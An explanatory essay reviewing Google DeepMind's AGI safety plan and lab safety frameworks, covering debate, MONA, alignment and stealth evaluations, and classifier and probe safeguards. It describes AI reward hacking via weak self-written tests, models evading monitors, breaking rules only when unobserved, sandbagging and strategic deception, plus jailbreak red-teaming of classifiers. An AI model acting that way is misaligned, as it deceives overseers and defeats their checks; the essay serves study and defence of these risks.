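The team kept to its plan on amplified oversight. Most of the effort goes into experiments with debate, but the team had not published them by July 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether debate was improving on the weak results reviewed in the plan. The team did publish a theoretical advance on obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides one false step among many difficult ones.

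In the older form of debate, the opponent has to choose a step to attack, and it will probably lose if it cannot find the false one. In prover-estimator debate, one AI (the prover) breaks its argument into steps, and the other (the estimator) states how likely each step is to be true. The prover must then say which of those probabilities is unreasonable.

Suppose a prover argues in 100 steps that a large program is secure. The estimator suspects a flaw but cannot locate it, so it gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is too low, but it cannot do this because it constructed the argument so that it cannot locate the flaw either.

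An honest prover with a correct argument of 100 steps would start from the same 37 per cent. The method therefore helps only if honest provers can show where the estimator's probabilities are too low. Shah and Farquhar describe the method as progress on obfuscated arguments but do not call the problem solved.

When the plan first appeared, one reader doubted that any version of debate could work. The reader thought debate assumed that the debaters already wanted the truth, and could not see how it would apply to an AI agent that acts over a long period unless people kept stopping the agent to hold another debate. One of the plan's authors replied that the debate is a game designed so that honesty is a winning move, that the theorems assume capable debaters, not well-meaning ones, and that the debate could also take place after the agent has acted. The author conceded that the strategy that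 is best in theory can differ from the one a model learns in training. The unpublished experiments would need to close that gap.

The team also studied people who check facts in AI outputs. The checkers did much better when an AI gave them evidence. When it also gave details such as its reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell. This is a concern for debate, in which the judge relies on arguments from AI systems, although a debate also includes an opponent with a reason to object.

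### Removing the reward for cheating

Debate is meant to help the overseer catch cheating. MONA, which limits how far ahead training optimizes, is meant to remove the incentive for some kinds of cheating, even when nobody can catch them. MONA was already in the 2025 plan, so it isn't evidence that the plan changed the team's direction.

In a hypothetical example, the coding AI that writes its own tests passes thorough tests 40 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, and weak tests every time, for a reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits this final reward to the earlier step of writing the tests, so the AI learns to write weak ones.

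Under MONA, the later result never affects the score for the tests. Suppose the overseer can't tell weak tests from thorough ones and gives both 0.7. The AI no longer has an incentive to cheat by weakening the tests, though it has no particular reason to write thorough ones either.

The overseer scores each step by predicting how useful it will be later, so the AI can still learn long plans if the overseer understands why they should work. The AI can explain its plan, and a second AI can point out weaknesses in the explanation.

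An AI trained with MONA cannot learn from successes that its overseer would not have predicted, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Shah accepts this limitation because a brilliant idea and a brilliant cheat can look the same to someone who understands neither. MONA also does not prevent cheating that happens within a single step and fools the overseer.

The underlying idea is old, and Shah described the team's contribution as showing in experiments that it works with existing language models. He thought frontier developers might plausibly use it if cheating across several steps became a serious problem. He also speculated that it could make current models more capable, since a model gets more information from a score for each step than from a single score at the end. The paper did not test this, and scoring every step would take much more human work.

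### Alignment evaluations

Researchers need alignment evaluations to tell whether any of these methods has produced an aligned model. Shah and Farquhar think projects in this area are usually either important or tractable, but not both. They consider automated auditing, in which AI systems put a model through many test situations, very tractable, but are unsure that it matters for existential safety. An evaluation that a deceptive model could not fool would be hugely important, but developing one seems very intractable.

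Deception detectors are hard to test because researchers need examples in which they know a model is deceiving them. They can train a model to deceive, but it may not resemble one that developed its own reasons to deceive and hides them well.

The team has therefore built evaluations that might catch the easier cases. Some use real situations from deployment to test whether a model takes an opportunity for sabotage. The realism makes the model less likely to recognise a test, and the researchers choose acts of sabotage that an aligned model would be very unlikely to commit. They guess that this could expose an early schemer but probably not a very competent one. Their auditing tool, Gram, also focuses on sabotage and is designed to look for the root cause of any misbehaviour.

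The team found that Gemini could behave worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it thought its strategic ability was being tested. A bad result may therefore overstate the danger. The more usual worry is that a model will behave better when it knows that someone is testing it, so a good result may understate the danger.

Google DeepMind's team worked on assessing how misaligned a model is, but fifteen months after it published the plan, there was still no reliable way to do so.

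### What limits the work

Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but that putting the ideas into practice is harder. Google has to produce a single set of Gemini weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, handling many languages and running quickly. A change that improves one can damage another that seems unrelated. For example, engineers might add training examples that make the model safer, then have to remove them because they also make it worse at something else.

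For this reason, Shah says, the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He advises outside researchers who want a company to use their work to measure whether a method solves the problem, how much computation it uses, and how much delay it adds. A method that needs several engineering teams to cooperate will be harder to adopt than a separate filter. His hiring needs have also shifted over the past year or two, toward people who will implement the obvious solution and away from people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

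One reader welcomed the 2025 plan but thought that safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depends less on good plans and research than on whether leaders agree to make moderate sacrifices.

The two explanations overlap. Gemini may well be fragile, but the number of safety changes Google can make also depends on staff, computing power and launch dates, all of which its leaders decide. Shah said that launch schedules matter a great deal and that his team can push for more time to run evaluations, within limits. If the team thinks a model is unsafe, Shah takes the concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who co-leads Gemini's post-training and can pass it further up. The team's role is advisory, so Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule its recommendation.

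Shah rejects the suggestion that his team needs a veto, because he doesn't see the company as an adversary. He notes that DeepMind has long paid for an AGI safety team it didn't need. There is also some evidence that Google will accept inconvenience for safety. Probes were a complicated change that affected many parts of its systems, and Shah and Farquhar credit the company's safety framework with getting preparations started well before they were needed. Delaying a launch for safety would be stronger evidence, because Google would be giving up time to competitors.

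What leaders will support may also change as models improve. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety, and Shah recalls that almost all of them named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. If leaders respond the same way, a written plan is useful mainly because it will be ready when they are willing to act on it.

Plans also bind the company only loosely. Shah prefers to say that his team is "planning" to do things rather than "committing" to them, because research can reverse what looks sensible. Two or three years earlier, some researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. He says most opinion is now closer to the opposite, that developers should filter it out. He would rather have outside auditors look closely at what companies do than have the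 public rely on promises. This approach leaves room for good judgement, but a change of leadership could also change the priorities without breaking any promise.

Google changed the lab's leadership in August 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change and that his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap. Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google.

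Later that month, Google announced internally that it would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who reviewed the internal email, first reported the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, replied that its remit, headcount, computing power and access to DeepMind would not change, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

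None of these reports says that Google moved the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the group behind the 2025 plan, though the headline of DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) could give that impression. The responsibility team, which did move, tests Google's models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. The move is therefore more directly relevant to the misuse half of the plan, in which the company decides what protection a model needs by testing what it can do.

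## How capability thresholds in safety frameworks create demand for research

Most of the projects in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan have no due date, but a safety framework can give them one. Once a lab sets a capability threshold, it needs a test for the dangerous ability, a forecast of when a model will have it, a safeguard that is ready by then, and an argument that the safeguard is good enough. If nobody yet knows how to produce one of these, the threshold in effect creates a research project with a deadline.

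Suppose a lab sets a threshold at a model that could guide an amateur through a ransomware attack on a hospital. The lab expects to have such a model in eighteen months, and its engineers need a year to build a filter into the product and test it. Its researchers then have six months to find a filter that works, or no time if the model arrives in a year.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to have one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

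### Google DeepMind's framework from 2024 to 2026

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind sets a threshold. Its researchers trace the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determine the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a role in that harm, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level. The framework's first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). One of its autonomy levels described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

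Dragan and colleagues thought these risks were beyond the models of the day, but they wanted the framework fully working by early 2025. That left less than a year to develop tests that could give early warning of a danger. The company's Frontier Safety Team wrote a set of evaluations, studied ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and collected predictions from expert forecasters.

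The tests also needed a margin. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the first version, the tests were supposed to give a warning before a model came within a factor of six of the threshold in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The company would test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Such a margin depends on approximate continuity, the assumption in the 2025 plan that Zvi disputed.

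Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, added a section on misalignment. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises this section as covering deceptive alignment, and Shah and Farquhar say no other company had yet included misalignment in such a framework. Researchers then needed something to measure. Testing whether a model has the goal of undermining its overseers is very hard, so they tested for two abilities it would need to succeed: stealth and situational awareness (working out and using the details of its own setting).

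Phuong and colleagues published the tests that May. In one, a model's settings allow only very short answers, but its task requires a long one. The model passes if it finds the limit and changes the settings. In another, the model answers customers' support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system sometimes checks for this. A model gets the highest score if it works out how the checks operate and breaks the rules only when it won't be caught.

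Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added harmful manipulation. In this case the research came first. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new threshold builds on the company's earlier work on how generative AI manipulates people, which had identified techniques of manipulation. The threshold raised the question of whether those techniques succeed, which the company investigated in experiments with volunteers. Version 3.0 also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced ML R&D abilities, because such models could cause harm before anyone outside the company had used them.

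Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. It has two, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The second reuses, almost word for word, the definition of a level that the company previously ranked as critical. Because of the lower rank, a model that reaches this level no longer needs a safety case. However, the company now has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which it did not have to do while it treated misalignment as exploratory.

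The new version also calls for better security for models that reach the misuse thresholds. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the standard now covers threats from insiders and well-funded criminal groups as well as ordinary hackers.

### The thresholds applied to Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to give itself time to prepare. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives the results for a model that reached one alert threshold but no critical level.

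| Area | Main tests | Result | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert questions and red-teaming | Accurate answers, but rarely new or detailed enough to help much | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | 12 hard challenges, then 13 harder ones | 11 of the 12 solved, none of the 13 | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Experiment with 610 people | More effective than written arguments on most measures, but no more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
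| ML R&D | Five research engineering tasks | Far below the alert level | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 11 situational awareness tests and 4 stealth tests | 3 and 1 solved | No acceptance criteria |

The cyber tests began with a study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years. For each attack, the researchers and outside experts estimated the cost of every phase and the share of that phase that AI could take over. In a simplified version, if phase i costs cᵢ and AI automates a fraction aᵢ of it, the attacker saves

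Σ aᵢ × cᵢ

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to break into the network. Automating half of that phase saves $30,000, while automating nine-tenths of a $5,000 phase saves only $4,500. A test is therefore most informative if it covers the expensive phases.

Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The scoring is deliberately generous. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once, so a model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has a 98 per cent chance of passing given 200 attempts.

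Once a model almost completes a test, its score no longer shows how far it is from the threshold. Google DeepMind had expected this and had already worked with an outside partner on a harder set of tasks, in which the model must carry a simulated attack through several stages. Gemini 3 Pro had a nearly perfect score on the older set but could not finish any of the 13 harder tasks, and on that evidence the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. Labs share some of this work through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among them on the main cyber thresholds and how to test for them.

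The CBRN result is harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert, and for a while Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on the biology benchmarks the company discusses, yet it did not reach the alert. In between, the company had redefined its thresholds to reflect expected real-world harm, not just ability. The new definition may well be better, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to a terrorist. But a company that can change a threshold can also cancel the research that depends on it. In this case, Google DeepMind kept its protections in place as a precaution.

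Outsiders can check little of this. Zvi objected that Google did not name the outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro, although known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts. For the next model, Google published only a brief summary of its threshold tests, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

### What changed with Gemini 4

Google's framework sets two critical levels for ML R&D. One is a substantial acceleration of AI progress, and the other is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was starting to automate some components of the work, with people still involved. On these findings, Gemini 4 reached neither level.

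For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had relied on the five engineering tasks. Version 3.1 also lets it use evidence about its own progress. Google reasons that a criminal might work harder than its testers to get dangerous chemistry out of a model, but nobody is likely to work much harder than Google at using a model for AI research.

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness also led to more work. The Gemini 3 Pro report had about three pages on misalignment. A year later, Google devoted about thirty pages to loss of control, including an alignment assessment that checked for specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Google also considered whether Gemini 4 recognised its CBRN tests or deliberately did badly in them, since a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well.

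Google also used vetted access, one of the safeguards in the 2025 plan. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that the model went first to people who protect computer systems.

### Anthropic's if-then rule

Anthropic set a heavier penalty for missing the deadline. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the rule in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2025. If a model reached a given level of ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. If it could not provide them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

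Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause, though many readers took the promise to be firm. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had found that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, which was sufficient for activation under its rule even though it had not shown that its model could provide such help.

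Such a case is difficult to make because written tests measure knowledge, whereas much laboratory work depends on skills learned through practice. Better evidence comes from trials in which novices do laboratory tasks, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. Google DeepMind considered early results from one such trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. These trials are slow and may be inconclusive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite nine months of further work and a large randomised trial of its own.

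To prevent misuse under ASL-3, Anthropic needed classifiers that would block help with these weapons and controls on who could access what. It also needed better security to prevent theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

Karnofsky, who stressed that his views were his own, believes Anthropic would not have protected its models so well without the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided on exemptions, and made sure partners who sold access to the models ran the same protections.

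Anthropic then had to explain why it thought all this was enough. Karnofsky helped write the resulting report and found that it made the company's weakest points easier to see. The report also discouraged colleagues from loosening safeguards, because they knew they would have to justify the change in the next update.

### Did the rule distort safety work?

Karnofsky nevertheless pushed for a year to change the policy. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the implied promise to pause with a list of safety goals. He argued that the old rule had worked for ASL-3 but was doing harm at higher levels.

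Anthropic had set its requirements by working backward from what would keep the risk low, rather than from what it could build in time. For the next capability levels, this seemed to mean protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He cites the think tank RAND, which judged that the top level of its security scale, used by several labs, was not yet achievable.

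Karnofsky thinks this had bad effects on both planning and risk assessments. Staff could gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline would come late. Neither approach had the urgency of the work on ASL-3. In the risk assessments, there was enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because Anthropic might have to stop work if it declared that the model had. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

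Even ASL-3 may have drawn effort away from better uses. Karnofsky worries that the focus on preventing weight theft led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He is also unsure whether blocking a few kinds of request so thoroughly was worth the attention it took. He would rather set goals that are ambitious but achievable.

Williams and Freund accept much of this. They agree one company cannot solve the problem alone, and they would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than retain a promise it was unlikely to honour. Their first reaction was still rather negative, and some of their objections stand. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while a report that admits to high risk and defends the release will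 not. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they fear other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

One of their suggestions is that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. A lab can keep such a promise even though it cannot guarantee that the research will succeed by a certain date.

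Karnofsky replies that, in his experience, staff acted because the leadership had publicly declared a goal and missing it would be embarrassing, not because of the threat of a pause. A list of goals can have the same effect, though he concedes that nobody knows yet whether it will.

Karnofsky's argument about planning is weaker than it looks, because ASL-3 is a counterexample. Anthropic set that goal based on what the risk seemed to require and learned only later that it was achievable. A company that chooses goals it already expects to meet might never have tried. His argument about assessment is stronger, and it applies to any lab that faces consequences for reporting its own bad news. Besides removing those consequences, a lab could have someone else do the assessment, but version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky says Anthropic wants to make such reviews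 regular but has little experience with them and few suitable reviewers.

Google DeepMind largely avoided the problem by promising less. It recommends very strong security for a model that could replace its AI researchers, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. It may also accept weaker security if that matches what other companies give similar models. For misuse, it can count a release as adding little risk if an equally capable public model already has few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but it means that a careless competitor can remove the deadline for Google DeepMind's safety research.

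### Research on risks that have no threshold

Most of these thresholds measure what a model can do, so a model's inclinations can get worse without triggering any alert, as two of the Gemini 3 Pro results show. The model used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade anyone, but it stayed far below the alert threshold because it was no better at changing minds. Outside testers also found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth.

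Both judgements are reasonable for that model, but they allow a lab to put off work on a bad inclination until a model can act on it, when there may be little time left. Version 3.1 partly fixes this, because the company now considers a model's inclinations when it judges misalignment risk. This creates demand for good alignment evaluations, but Shah and Farquhar doubt that anyone can yet build one that a model skilled at deception could not fool.

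Structural risks fit capability thresholds even less well. Google DeepMind worries about ML R&D partly because it could concentrate economic power, cause instability between countries, and speed up progress too much for institutions to keep up. It found these risks too abstract and unprecedented to model quantitatively, so it set the thresholds by overall judgement. When a model crosses a threshold, the response is mostly security and safeguards on use. These measures might prevent theft of the model, but they would do little to limit the economic power of the company that owns it.

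If researchers can find a rough way to measure such a risk, they may be able to set a threshold for it. Shah and Farquhar favour this approach because a company can use a number to make decisions that would otherwise need an expert each time. Their team worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one scale of overall ability. The team wanted an early sign that AI progress was speeding up, and has also used the scale to decide which models to assess first.

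Other research doesn't produce an obvious number to compare with a threshold. No threshold in Google DeepMind's framework depends on whether debate works, so research on debate continues only because the team's plan calls for it and the company is willing to fund it. It also competes for staff with work that has a deadline. Karnofsky describes this as a drawback of demanding frameworks: the employees who care most about safety often end up doing the work the framework requires, and may have to set aside work they think matters more.

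## Research produced by the misuse category

Most of the thresholds that set deadlines for safety research concern misuse, and some of the resulting work is already used in products. All of this work assumes that some users are hostile. Shah and colleagues observe that societies prevent deliberate harm by making it difficult and unappealing, for instance through the threat of prison. AI could weaken both protections by giving one person the expertise and labour that a serious attack used to require from many people, and by helping that person escape detection. Laws, police forces and norms would adapt, but usually not quickly.

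Google DeepMind aims to prevent misuse by blocking hostile users' access to dangerous capabilities, through safeguards on use and security against theft of the model's weights. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, so most of the research is about separating harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

### How much a model helps a novice

Uplift studies compare novices with and without access to an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Novices attempted a series of tasks that stand in for reverse genetics, a virology technique. Those with access to language models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than those without.

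Few people in either group completed it, though, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of finishing from 5 to 10 per cent. With 100 people in each group, about five would finish without the model and about ten with it, and that difference could well be due to chance.

The exploratory analyses were less reassuring. Novices with a model found it easier to start tasks and got further through the protocols before time ran out. A real attacker might not have a time limit. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, such as keeping a cell culture sterile. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show how much models from late 2026 would help.

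Other researchers test the part of the work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some Python experience attempted longer programming tasks, usually one each. These studies are easier to repeat for each new model, but they don't test manual skill.

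Testers can also underestimate a model by using it badly. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which techniques including giving models tools and room to reason improved scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. They want labs to test models without safeguards and to try hard to get good results. Nobody knows how much effort is enough, because there is always another way to improve a score.

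### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

The obvious safeguard for a model that can give dangerous help is to train it to refuse. Refusal training is useful but shallow, and Shah and colleagues doubt that it can ever be fully robust. They note that image recognition researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on a similar problem over a decade and largely failed to solve it. Labs therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

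Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company makes training data for classifiers that block forbidden requests and answers. Researchers first write a constitution, a list of principles that separates acceptable content, such as recipes for mustard, from forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude, Anthropic's model, then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate these into other languages and rewrite them in various styles, including those of known attacks. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers, and add ordinary queries from a contractor so that the classifiers learn not to block too much. If a new kind of attack appears, they can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

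In an automated test of 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers increased computing cost by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, wrongful refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. An early prototype of its classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people, but it took a lot of computation to run and refused too many harmless requests. In a public demonstration in February 2025, the system held for five days before four of the 339 participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes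 that the demonstration favoured the attackers because they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it out, and because the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, which replaces the separate classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that checks the request and answer together, because an answer can look innocent on its own. This worked better but cost 50 per cent more. To save money, they added a cheaper detector that sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The cheaper detector can be allowed many false alarms because it never refuses anything by itself. In the final version, it is a probe that passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

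| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent. It also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries, but that compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. In the side-by-side comparison, the older design refused 0.073 per cent, so the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

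The improvement in robustness is probably real but less certain than the table suggests. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries and one in the final system in 198,000. If the final system were no better than the older one, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

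Even a perfect count of weaknesses would leave a gap in the safety case. Red-teaming shows how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers still need a way to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Anthropic can estimate how many hours its testers need, but it has no comparable figure for how long a terrorist would keep trying.

### Why probes are cheap

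Let x be the list of numbers that represents one token (a word or part of a word) inside the model. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes the total into that range. Researchers set w and b by training on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless.

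The model already computes x to write its answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per number. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters. A small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. They also found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores works better than averaging those of two separate classifiers.

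Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to make probes reliable enough for Google's products. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because a criminal and a security engineer often ask nearly the same thing.

Long inputs caused the most trouble. The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, so if ten tokens score 1 and the other 99,990 score 0, the average is 0.0001 and the probe doesn't flag the input. It missed 99 per cent of the harmful requests in very long inputs. Training on long inputs helped but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead changed the design so that the probe scores stretches of ten tokens and reports the highest result. The new probe missed 3 per cent, even though they trained it only on shorter inputs.

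| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a short, ordinary request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short harmful request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses a harmful request in a very long input | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses a conversation that turns harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses a harmful request from automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

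Kramár and colleagues combine these and other results into one error figure, 2.64 per cent for the probe and 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures look small partly because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Google chose this weighting because nearly all traffic is harmless and it does not want to annoy its users. The weighting is defensible for a product, but a reader who saw only the combined figure might not realize that the probe missed more than two-fifths of the automated attacks.

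In the best arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting. They also tested the techniques only on users' inputs, not on the model's answers.

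The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, for part of the research. It found a probe design about as good as their own. This is a modest early example of AI doing safety research, on a task where a program can score each attempt.

### How many harmless users a good classifier blocks

Even a very low error rate causes many wrongful refusals when almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks harmless ones at the 0.05 per cent rate Anthropic reported, it will block 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones each day.

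It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98 per cent of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. At the 0.38 per cent of Anthropic's first system, it would block 38,000 harmless requests. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the chance that a blocked request is dangerous is

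p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With p at one in 100,000, this chance depends mostly on f. Halving f would nearly double the chance, while catching all 100 dangerous requests instead of 95 would barely change it.

A lab therefore can't treat one flag as proof of bad intent, and how it responds to the flagged user matters. The simplest response is to end the conversation. Shah and colleagues suggest gentler ones, such as adding an instruction that reminds the model to be careful, or handing the request to a weaker model that couldn't give much dangerous help. Using the weaker model also lets the lab keep watching how a user it suspects behaves.

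### Investigating accounts and vetting users

Repeated flags are much better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If those 10 million requests come from 500,000 people who each send 20, and if errors strike at random, the chance that a harmless user triggers three false alarms in a day is about one in 7 million. The whole service would have fewer than one such user a day. The lab could have a person review every account with three flags, then restrict or ban the abusive ones. Anthropic says that outside a demonstration it could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers in response.

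Errors are not random, though. A virologist or a security engineer may trigger false alarms every day for the same reason, and will look far more suspicious than a criminal who asks one careful question. As a lab gets better at following up repeated flags, it increasingly needs a way to recognise legitimate users like these.

Vetted access is meant to let a lab be strict with the public without locking out the experts who most need the model. Shah and colleagues propose that a lab first decide which uses justify access to a dangerous capability, then ask applicants who they are and what they intend to do. The lab would keep checking whether their requests match the stated purpose. Banks already make similar checks, looking for sudden changes in activity or a change in who owns an account, and American guidance asks companies that make DNA to order to check that a customer is a legitimate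 scientist.

The comparison with banking also shows that some people try to evade such rules. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their payments to avoid the reports, and lawmakers had to make the splitting itself a crime. Vetting also reduces users' privacy and delays honest applicants. Shah and colleagues support vetting by analogy with other industries and offer no experiments, so there is much less evidence for it than for classifiers.

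### Removing dangerous knowledge

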